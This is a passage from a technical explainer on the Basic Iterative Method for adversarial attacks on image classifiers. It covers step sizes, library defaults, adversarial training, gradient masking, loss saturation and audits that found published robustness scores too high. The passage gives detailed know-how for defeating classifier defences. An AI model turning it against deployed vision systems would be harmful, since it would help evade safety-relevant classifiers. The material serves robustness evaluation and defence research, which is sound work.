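An attacker can stop BIM as soon as the classifier is wrong, which Tuna and colleagues call BIM-A, or take all T steps regardless, which they call BIM-B. BIM-A leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. The extra steps in BIM-B are meant to push the image further, so that the model gives the wrong answer with more confidence. Tuna and colleagues used BIM-B, which they say attackers mostly prefer.

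With the same α and T, both versions follow the same path until BIM-A stops. BIM-A succeeds if the model misclassifies any image along the path, while BIM-B succeeds only if the model misclassifies the last one. BIM-A's success rate on the attacked model therefore cannot be lower than BIM-B's. The rates are the same if images stay misclassified once the attack has succeeded, but they can differ if the path swings back and forth. In the example with α = ε = 8, suppose the model gives a wrong answer whenever the gain is above 10. BIM-A then succeeds at step 2, while BIM-B succeeds only if T is even.

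Foolbox stops at the first success by default, while Torchattacks and ARES take every step and return the last image. This can greatly affect how much the attack changes an image. When Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with ARES's default budget and step size, the median attack needed three steps, after which ARES would take another 17.

Foolbox also treats the budget differently. By default, its BIM function uses the ε that the user enters only as the starting point for a 20-round binary search, which repeatedly narrows a range of values to find a small budget at which the attack works on each image. The search changes α along with ε so that their ratio stays the same.

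An ordinary BIM run tests whether the attack can fool the model within a given budget, while the search estimates how large a budget the attack needs. An evaluator can calculate robust accuracy from the search results by counting the correctly classified images for which it found no adversarial example within, say, 8/255. But someone who enters 8/255, leaves the search on and counts every success has not tested the model at that budget, because some of the adversarial images may have larger changes.

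### Rounding to whole pixel values

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The 2016 attack needed no rounding because it began with whole numbers and changed them in steps of 1. Steps of 1.6 produce fractions, as do Foolbox's default steps of 12.75 and PGD's random start. The default steps in Torchattacks and ARES correspond to whole numbers on this scale, but neither library's BIM code rounds the result if the user chooses another step size.

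Petrov and Hospedales point out that rounding can undo an attack, and they rounded all their images before testing them. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level, which is little compared with a budget of 16 but matters much more when the attacker looks for the smallest possible change, as Foolbox's search does. If every change is smaller than half a level, rounding restores the original image exactly. Papernot and colleagues also note that some changes that fool a model are too small for an 8-bit image to record.

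Success rates measured on unrounded images apply to an attacker who can feed fractional pixel values directly into the network. They may be lower for an attacker who must submit an ordinary image file.

### BIM with an L2 budget

BIM also has a version for an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with an L2 budget can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Taking only the sign of each slope no longer gives the best small step, so the attack moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length:

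xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · g/‖g‖₂

g is the gradient at the current image and ‖g‖₂ is its length. In the two-pixel example, the slopes at the clean image are 6 and 2. With α = 2, ordinary BIM moves both pixels by 2, while the L2 version moves them by about 1.90 and 0.63.

An L2 budget also changes the projection, because clipping each pixel separately does not enforce it. If the L2 length of the total change exceeds the budget, the ARES code shrinks the whole change by the same factor and then clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Tuna and colleagues' distinction between clipping and projecting would make sense here, but it reflects the choice of budget, not a difference between BIM and PGD.

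A budget of 16 allows much smaller changes under L2 than under L∞. Dong and colleagues set their L2 budget at 16√N, where N is the number of values in the image. This is the L2 length of a change that moves every value by 16, about 6,200 for an image with 150,528 values. This budget permits every change that an L∞ budget of 16 permits, as well as much larger changes to some pixels.

The ARES default can cause the opposite problem. A user who switches the norm to L2 but leaves ε at 4/255 limits the attack to a total change of length 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. Spread evenly over the same image, that is about a hundredth of a level per value, which rounding to whole levels would erase. A model could look very robust under this setting simply because the attack could barely change the image.

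### The gap on Inception v3

Kurakin and colleagues still measured 25.9% accuracy under BIM, and a separate sample of 102 images in the first Kurakin paper gave a similar 28.4%. Dong and colleagues, however, reported a 100% success rate. Differences in settings do not obviously explain the gap.

| | Kurakin and colleagues, second paper | Dong and colleagues, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 50,000 ImageNet validation images | 1,000 validation images that all seven models in the study classified correctly |
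| Score | Accuracy over all images | Share misclassified |
| Step size | 1 | 1.6 |
| Number of steps | 20 | 10 |
| Tα/ε | 1.25 | 1 |
| Result | 25.9% accuracy | 100% success |

Adjusting for the difference in scoring widens the gap. In the second Kurakin paper, the model misclassified 74.1% of all images under attack. Under Dong's rule, BIM's success rate would be about 67%, assuming that every image the model classified correctly under attack was one it had also classified correctly before. The choice of images is also an unlikely explanation, because images that seven different models all classify correctly are probably clearer than average and so should be harder to attack.

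The step size does not explain the gap either. Dong and colleagues ran another test on Inception v3 with steps of 1 and budgets from 1 to 40, increasing the number of steps in proportion to the budget. BIM's success rate again soon reached 100%. If they took one step per unit of budget, as their rule α = ε/T implies, the attack used 16 steps at a budget of 16.

On the same network and images, the first 16 steps of the 2016 attack should be identical to those of the other attack. Both start at the clean image and move each pixel by 1 per step, and clipping to the budget cannot take effect before step 17. The gap between their results remains unexplained. Either the last four steps undid the attack on about a third of the images, which seems unlikely, or something else differed, such as the trained weights, the preparation of the images or the code.

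A published success rate for BIM is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the attack. Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the CleverHans version and every setting, and to use the same version when comparing new results with old ones. The library's developers change the first part of its version number whenever a bug fix would alter a benchmark result.

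## Defences that stop one step but not several

The number of steps matters most when the target is a model trained to resist attacks. Researchers use BIM to test defences because some of these models withstood one-step attacks almost completely but failed when the attacker took several smaller steps. Developers usually build such models through adversarial training, in which they attack some of the training images, keep the correct labels, and train the network on the results. They make new attacked images throughout training, using the network's current weights, so the attacks change as the network does.

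### One-step training on ImageNet

Goodfellow and colleagues had already used FGSM in this way on small models. In their second 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet by training an Inception v3 on batches of 32 images, with half of each batch replaced by attacked versions. The attack took one full-size step towards the class the model rated least likely. They chose a random budget of up to 16 for each image, because networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only at that budget.

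The table gives top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation images, with a budget of 16 for the attacks.

| Attack | Standard training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against the one-step attack by 44 points, to within four points of clean accuracy, but it did not help against BIM, where the adversarially trained model scored 2.7 points below the standard one. That gap is too large to be sampling noise with 50,000 images, but it may only reflect chance differences between two training runs. The least-likely-class variant of BIM fooled the adversarially trained model on 98.5% of images, so adversarial examples still existed within the allowed perturbation size for almost every image.

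Kurakin and colleagues found that training on any one-step method made the model more robust to all the one-step methods they tested. An evaluator could therefore have tried several one-step attacks and still missed the weakness.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the model did better on attacked images than on clean ones. Its top-1 accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 88.7% under FGSM at a budget of 8, and 87.0% at a budget of 16. At the larger budget, the attack must therefore have changed the model's answer from wrong to right on at least 10.4% of the images.

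Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the change it makes to an image can contain information about that label. They count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

The linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s shows how a perturbation can reveal the label. Its gradient signs are the same for every image of a class, so FGSM adds the same pattern to every 3 and the opposite pattern to every 7. Anyone who knows the two patterns can identify the digit from the pattern alone. The linear classifier cannot benefit from these patterns because they always raise its loss. A deep network is more flexible and can learn to treat such a pattern as evidence for the correct class.

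BIM also uses the true label, yet the effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used an iterative attack. They suggest that iterative attacks produce more diverse and less predictable output. In a network with a curved loss, the gradient signs can change after each step in ways that depend on the individual image, so the final perturbation is a less reliable clue to the class. This explanation is plausible, but they presume it and did not test it separately. For one-step tests, they recommend replacing the true label with the model's own prediction.

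Label leaking can go unnoticed when an attack also causes many errors. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier from the paper that introduced FGSM and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than the leaked labels prevented.

Label leaking does not explain why the model in the table failed against BIM. The model was trained with an attack that did not use the true label, and its accuracy under that attack stayed below its clean accuracy.

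### How training can weaken the attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined the same Inception v3 and found a different cause. Adversarial training lowers the loss on whatever images the attack produces. It can do this by making the network robust or by changing the weights so that the attack produces weak images. A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the clean image, so a sharp bend in the loss close to that image is enough to send the attack in a poor direction. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to point to adversarial examples that exist.

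Tramèr and colleagues compared the one-step attack with an iterative attack on 1,000 test images. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the highest loss they could find on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained model. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, fell from 0.13 on the standard model to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. The gradient's average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not disappeared, but it had become less useful for predicting the loss further from the original image.

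Adding a random first step restored much of the attack's strength. Tramèr and colleagues moved every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then used the other half for a gradient step from the new position. The table shows the share of 10,000 test images that each model misclassified at a budget of about 16. All three attacks targeted the least likely class.

| Attack | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
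|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the standard model, two gradient steps worked best. On the trained model, a random first step did better than one that followed the gradient at the clean image. A second gradient step still more than doubled the model's error rate, because the attacker could recalculate the gradient away from the clean image.

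The one-step images made with the trained model were also weaker against other networks. They caused an undefended Inception v4 to misclassify 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for images made with the standard Inception v3. If the trained model had only learned to handle strong perturbations, its images should not have become easier to classify for a network without adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed to break this link by making some of the training images with other, fixed models, because the network being trained cannot weaken an attack that doesn't use its gradients. This reduced the highest error rate under a set of transfer attacks from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3. However, error rates under white-box iterative attacks stayed about the same, so the method protected against attackers without access to the model but not against BIM.

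### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can work against multi-step attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it work on CIFAR-10 by starting each FGSM step from a random point within the budget. They trained a small residual network with a budget of 8/255 and tested it using PGD with 50 steps of 2/255 and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
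|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best one-step version trained in about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for PGD, and its robust accuracy was within five points of PGD's. Wong and colleagues also trained small MNIST networks that they could check exactly. For the FGSM-trained network, they proved that 96.8% of test images had no adversarial example within a budget of 0.1 on a 0 to 1 scale, so that robustness was not a result of gradient masking.

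The two scores of zero come from a sudden collapse, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. A network that has become fairly robust loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while its accuracy under FGSM rises. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse on CIFAR-10 around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so someone monitoring training with FGSM alone would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

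The loss became much less linear at the same time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine similarity between the gradient at each clean image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. This similarity, which would be 1 for a linear loss, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then, FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, which never produced an average loss more than 5% higher.

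Even a tiny network can collapse this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters, small patterns of weights that slide across the image. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. When they set it to zero, the gradient similarity rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deeper networks.

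Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that it makes the training images more varied. When FGSM starts from a clean image, it changes each pixel by either the full budget or nothing, so the network may become robust only to those changes. In support of this, they found that when PGD attacked a collapsed model, its pixel changes were more often between zero and the full budget. The first pixel in the two-pixel example likewise raises the loss most at a value between the two.

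Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD images after moving every pixel to the edge of its budget. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the network did not need to see intermediate changes. They argue that a random start helps because it reduces the average size of the perturbation, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. When training was stopped early, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, and FGSM with a random start gave 45.60%.

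This result is strong evidence against the idea that random starts work by adding variety. It is consistent with the observation that collapsed networks are vulnerable to intermediate changes, since a network can have that weakness whatever caused the collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests instead that random starts help a network recover after it begins to collapse. In its main test, FGSM training without random starts still produced a robust network when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

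A random start lets FGSM training work at larger budgets, but training still collapses if the budget is large enough. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, the random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets. The collapse is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy under the attack suddenly dropped.

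### Training on several steps

If one-step training fails because the attack is too weak, training on a stronger one might help. Kurakin and colleagues tried this with iterative attacks in 2016, but the training took a lot of computation, the model did not become robust, and its clean accuracy fell significantly. They thought much larger models might be necessary.

A year later, Mądry and colleagues reported the opposite result with PGD from random starts. For MNIST, they trained with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on a 0 to 255 scale.

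| Test | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the same number of steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest attack tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest attack was PGD, with 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Accuracy still fell as the attack became stronger, but it did not collapse. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between FGSM and the strongest attack was about 10 points, compared with about 51 points between the one-step attack and BIM on the Inception v3 trained with one-step attacks.

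Network size explains part of the difference between the two papers. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small MNIST network on PGD images, it gave the same answer for every image, although it could learn the task from clean images. Larger networks learned to resist the attack. But size alone may not be enough. Kurakin and colleagues also trained Inception models with up to twice the usual number of filters on one-step attacks, and none was nearly as accurate under iterative attacks as on clean images.

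The training recipes also differed. Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images only. In the standard recipe used by Kurakin and colleagues, half the images in each batch were clean, and each attacked image had 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so attacked images made up about 23% of the total weight. PGD training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by about eight points, from 95.2% with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues accepted this loss, whereas Kurakin and colleagues regarded a large loss of clean accuracy as a reason to reject iterative training.

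The datasets also differ. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST is unusually easy to defend, because converting every pixel to black or white makes a model similarly robust without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore better evidence that PGD training works. ImageNet is harder to defend, but some robustness is possible at small perturbation budgets. Wong and colleagues used FGSM with random starts to train a ResNet-50 that kept 43.4% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255, with clean accuracy of only 60.9% and 55.5% respectively. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

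Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their networks. According to the pages for the *mnist challenge* (2017) and the *cifar10 challenge* (2017), they first kept the weights secret, then released them in October and December 2017 and opened leaderboards for white-box attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote in 2020 that nobody had broken the larger PGD-trained models in public challenges. Many other defences from the same period had failed completely by then.

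Newer models have far surpassed the CIFAR-10 result of 45.8%. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the same budget and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a much larger network, trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is generally stronger than 20-step PGD, so the real improvement is probably greater than the 28-point difference.

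Adversarial training remains the basis of these models, and *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as the most effective defence. The paper also reports that robust accuracy fluctuates sharply early in training and later declines on test images while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. A score under a multi-step attack can also overstate a model's robustness. The second-ranked model on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a different attack reduced that to 73.10%.

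## How BIM can overstate a model's robustness

BIM overstates a model's robustness whenever it misses an adversarial example that exists within the budget. Sometimes the cause is gradient masking, which in some defences is severe enough to stop BIM as well as FGSM. In other cases the gradients are usable, but the evaluator chose a poor step size or stopped too soon. These causes need different remedies, but an evaluator can't tell them apart from the accuracy figure alone.

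### A fixed step size

BIM's steps never get shorter, so a pixel can jump back and forth across its best value, as it did in the two-pixel example. Its update rule also doesn't depend on how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD) to correct these weaknesses.

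APGD begins with a step of 2ε, which is long enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its range to the other. It then checks its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run fall after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step size there.

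After halving the step, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. In the two-pixel example, BIM would have reached (3, 8), the best image in the box, if its step had been halved from 2 to 1 once it began to alternate. APGD also uses momentum, combining 75% of each new move with 25% of the previous one. The user chooses only the number of steps.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. These used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy loss, APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, though. Robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, the fixed-step version that most often did best.

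A well-chosen fixed step is therefore almost as effective as APGD on average, but the best choice varied from model to model. Where APGD lost, the version with a very large step of 2ε usually did best. Croce and Hein suspect that gradients were of little use on those models and that large steps worked better because they made the search partly random. APGD can also lose to a moderate fixed step. It did so by 11 points on the CIFAR-100 model that Doldo and colleagues tested.

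### Too few steps

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined a defence that combines the predictions of several networks. It trains the networks to differ in how they rate the wrong classes, in the hope that one small change cannot fool them all. The original tests used BIM, PGD and BIM with momentum, each with ten steps of ε/10. These settings give a Tα/ε of 1, so BIM can move a pixel by the full ε only if all ten steps go in the same direction.

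The original evaluation reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues started from that evaluation's code and strengthened the attack in stages.

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
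| A different attack added | 5% |
| The different attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Changing the step size and the number of steps accounted for 38 of the 48 points. Going beyond 250 steps made no difference. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues added starts from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies, then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back towards the clean image.

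Croce and Hein's results also suggest that the ensemble's gradients were usable. The ensemble's inventors had reported 30.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.02. APGD reduced this to 0.18% with 100 steps on the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

The original results contained warning signs. BIM tended to do better than PGD, which is odd because the two differ only in their starting points. At 0.02, the ensemble also scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model. Testing three attacks gave little protection against a bad choice of settings, because the attacks were so similar that they were likely to fail together. Carlini and colleagues also call BIM and PGD nearly identical, and recommend running one of them alongside a genuinely different attack.

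They also report, as a rough guide, that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one published attack needed a million. The simplest check is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises, which would mean the original attack stopped too early. If the rate doesn't rise, the attack may have found every adversarial example within the budget, but it may also be stuck in a cycle or have no gradient to follow.

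### A single start at the clean image

BIM always starts from the clean image, where the gradient may be especially misleading. On the Inception v3 trained with one-step attacks, for example, a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient. In the extreme case, if the gradient at the clean image is exactly zero for every pixel, BIM never changes the image, no matter how many steps it runs.

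Random starts let the attack take a different path through the box on each run. If one run has a 5% chance of fooling the model on a particular image, ten independent runs have about a 40% chance and a hundred have about a 99% chance. Repeating BIM doesn't improve the odds unless the model itself is random.

The best evidence that one start is usually enough comes from Mądry and colleagues, who ran PGD from 100,000 random points per image and found that the final losses were tightly clustered on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks. They acknowledge that isolated peaks with a much higher loss may still exist. Their experiment also used networks on which gradient attacks worked well, so it is weak evidence about defences that disrupt gradients. Even a small difference in loss can matter when an image lies close to the boundary between a right and a wrong answer.

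Restarts did matter in some later evaluations. Three attempts per image lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 10% to 7%, and Tramèr and colleagues write that repeated attempts can often lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing random starts at least once, and note that earlier work found that using at least ten is effective.

### When the cross-entropy gradient disappears

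A model can also stop BIM by being very confident. The class scores that go into softmax are called logits. With two classes, let m be the margin, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other. The probability of the true class is then

p(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels is

∇J = −(1 − p(y)) · ∇m

As the model becomes more confident, the factor 1 − p(y) shrinks roughly as e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin. It is about 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. This shrinkage alone does not affect BIM, which uses only the sign of each slope.

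The factor becomes a problem when the computer rounds it to exactly zero. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it rounds p(y) to 1 once the margin passes about 17. If the program subtracts that rounded value from 1, it gets zero. In a classifier with a single output, this makes every pixel's gradient zero, and BIM returns the clean image.

A classifier with a separate logit for each class has more room. Its gradient is

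∇J = −(1 − p(y)) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

where z stands for a logit and the sum covers the wrong classes. The first term still disappears at a margin of about 17. The second can survive much longer, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent very small numbers even though it cannot distinguish 1 from a number just below it. The probabilities of the wrong classes become zero only when the margins reach roughly 90. Between those two points, BIM can still raise the wrong classes' logits, but its gradient no longer includes the push to lower the true class's logit.

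A model can have large margins without being robust. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes every margin 100 times larger but leaves every prediction unchanged, so the same adversarial examples exist as before. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry in the gradient of a published CIFAR-10 model was zero, and that 100 steps of PGD were ineffective against it. Dividing the model's logits by 10, 100 or 1,000 made PGD's estimate of its robustness much more accurate.

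A better step-size rule cannot fix this, because the attack still needs a direction to step in. With the cross-entropy loss, even APGD only reduced the same model's accuracy from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67%. A combination of stronger attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

One remedy is to attack the logits directly with the margin loss, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced for this purpose:

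largest wrong logit − z_y

This loss is positive exactly when the model gives a wrong answer. With two classes, its gradient is −∇m, which has no probability factor that could round to zero. The gradient's size still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could cause numerical trouble here too.

Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

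DLR = (largest wrong logit − z_y) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Suppose the true class has a logit of 40 and the next two have 10 and 5. The DLR loss is then −30/35, or about −0.86. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change this ratio. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it cannot replace cross-entropy in a two-class problem.

Changing the loss made more difference than changing the step-size rule. On the same 43 models, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The margin loss and DLR gave similar results on most models, but the attack with the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker on some and never more than five points stronger.

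Saturation can combine with other faults. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that replaces the usual training loss with one based on distances to a fixed reference point for each class. The model's largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, a gap large enough to make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so scale was only part of the problem. When they then attacked the distances the model uses to choose a class, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

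Another defence in their study had each of several networks predict part of a binary code for the class. Its software applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, softmax and another logarithm in turn, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The defence's inventors had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and used the margin loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and counted the attack as successful if it worked at any step.

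### Defences without usable gradients

Some defences block gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this obfuscated gradients, to distinguish it from masking that a network learns during training. They attribute it to operations without a useful derivative, randomness, or very long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode.

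Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change to the pixel usually doesn't change this row, so the encoding's gradient is zero almost everywhere and BIM can't use it to choose how to change the pixel. An attacker can get around this by using the real encoding on the forward pass and a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

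A model that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding in their attack. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the model weaker. The model was trained on an attack that the encoding also hindered, so it did not learn to resist a better one.

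BIM needs a different change against random defences. If a model randomly resizes an image or switches off some of its units, each gradient describes only one random version of the model, and a step that fools this version may not fool the next. The attacker can average the gradients from many random versions before each step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step against a defence that randomly switches off units, and also corrected a numerical fault. The defended model's accuracy fell to zero at a budget of 0.031. The defence's original evaluation had used a single gradient step.

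Averaging gradients can also help against a deterministic defence when the loss is extremely jagged. One defence in the study by Tramèr and colleagues keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can abruptly change which values it keeps. During a 400-step PGD attack, the loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step reduced the model's accuracy to 0.16%, compared with the published 50.0%.

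In all these cases, the attacker can still take small steps and clip them to the budget as BIM does, but has to replace the gradient, and the right replacement depends on the defence. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an adaptive attack.

### How often published scores were too high

Three large re-evaluations found that published robust accuracies were often far too high.

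| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without proof | Six failed completely and one partly |
| Croce and Hein | 49 models without randomness, from recent papers | 48 scored below the published figure, 13 of them by more than 10 points |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences | All 13 scored substantially lower |

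In the 2018 audit by Athalye and colleagues, all seven defences that failed relied on obfuscated gradients, while the two that held up used adversarial training. One of these two was the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. The audit measured its accuracy under attack at 47% and could not reduce it below the level Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

Croce and Hein ran the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every model without tuning it. Two of the attacks are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a DLR loss aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that fools the model. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks does.

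The median drop across the 49 models was about four points, but eight models lost more than 30. The one model that did not score lower came within 0.03 points of its published figure, which its developers had obtained using 200 steps of a PGD variant and 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomized models. All nine scored below their published figures, seven by more than ten points.

Of the four attacks, APGD with cross-entropy is the closest to BIM. Run alone, it gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for only 21 of the 49 models, while APGD with DLR did so for 45. On the model where it did worst, the cross-entropy version left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did, whereas the DLR version was never more than 12 points behind. An evaluator who improved BIM's step size but kept its cross-entropy loss could therefore still miss almost every adversarial example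 on some models.

These audits don't show what share of all defences fail. Croce and Hein could test only models they could obtain or retrain, and Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, which may explain some of the smaller drops.

The two 2020 audits disagree about how much of this work a fixed set of attacks can do. Croce and Hein argue that evaluations go wrong because researchers must tune their attacks for each defence, so they propose AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Nearly all the papers they re-examined had already tried an adaptive attack, often by reusing one that had broken an older defence.

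A standard set of attacks can identify a bad defence without measuring its robustness accurately. Both audits tested a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of one model with this defence under attack from a published 52.4% to 18.50%, but that figure was still too high, since a longer run of Square Attack left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Tramèr and colleagues used a tailored attack to bring a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

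### Checks on a BIM result

An evaluator can often detect a failed attack by comparing it with a weaker one. For instance, a multi-step attack should reduce accuracy more than a single-step attack. In the published evaluation of the Sabre defence, however, accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists this among several departures from recommended practice and reports that correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence.

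A transfer attack should not beat a white-box attack either, because an attacker who has the model's weights can also use images made on another model. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its original evaluation. Transferred images reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. The white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the images.

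Random noise provides a similar comparison. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any of them fools the model on an image where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs improvement.

Increasing the budget should never raise accuracy, and a very large budget should bring it to zero. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must give the same answer for all of them, which can be right for only one class. Yet the defence based on binary codes still had nearly 40% accuracy at this budget on a ten-class problem, so the attack had clearly failed. Its inventors took the sharp fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but overlooked that accuracy should have fallen much further.

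Papers often include BIM in such checks. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) and *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) both report that BIM and PGD are stronger than FGSM against their models, that white-box attacks are stronger than black-box ones, and that accuracy falls to zero at large perturbation budgets.

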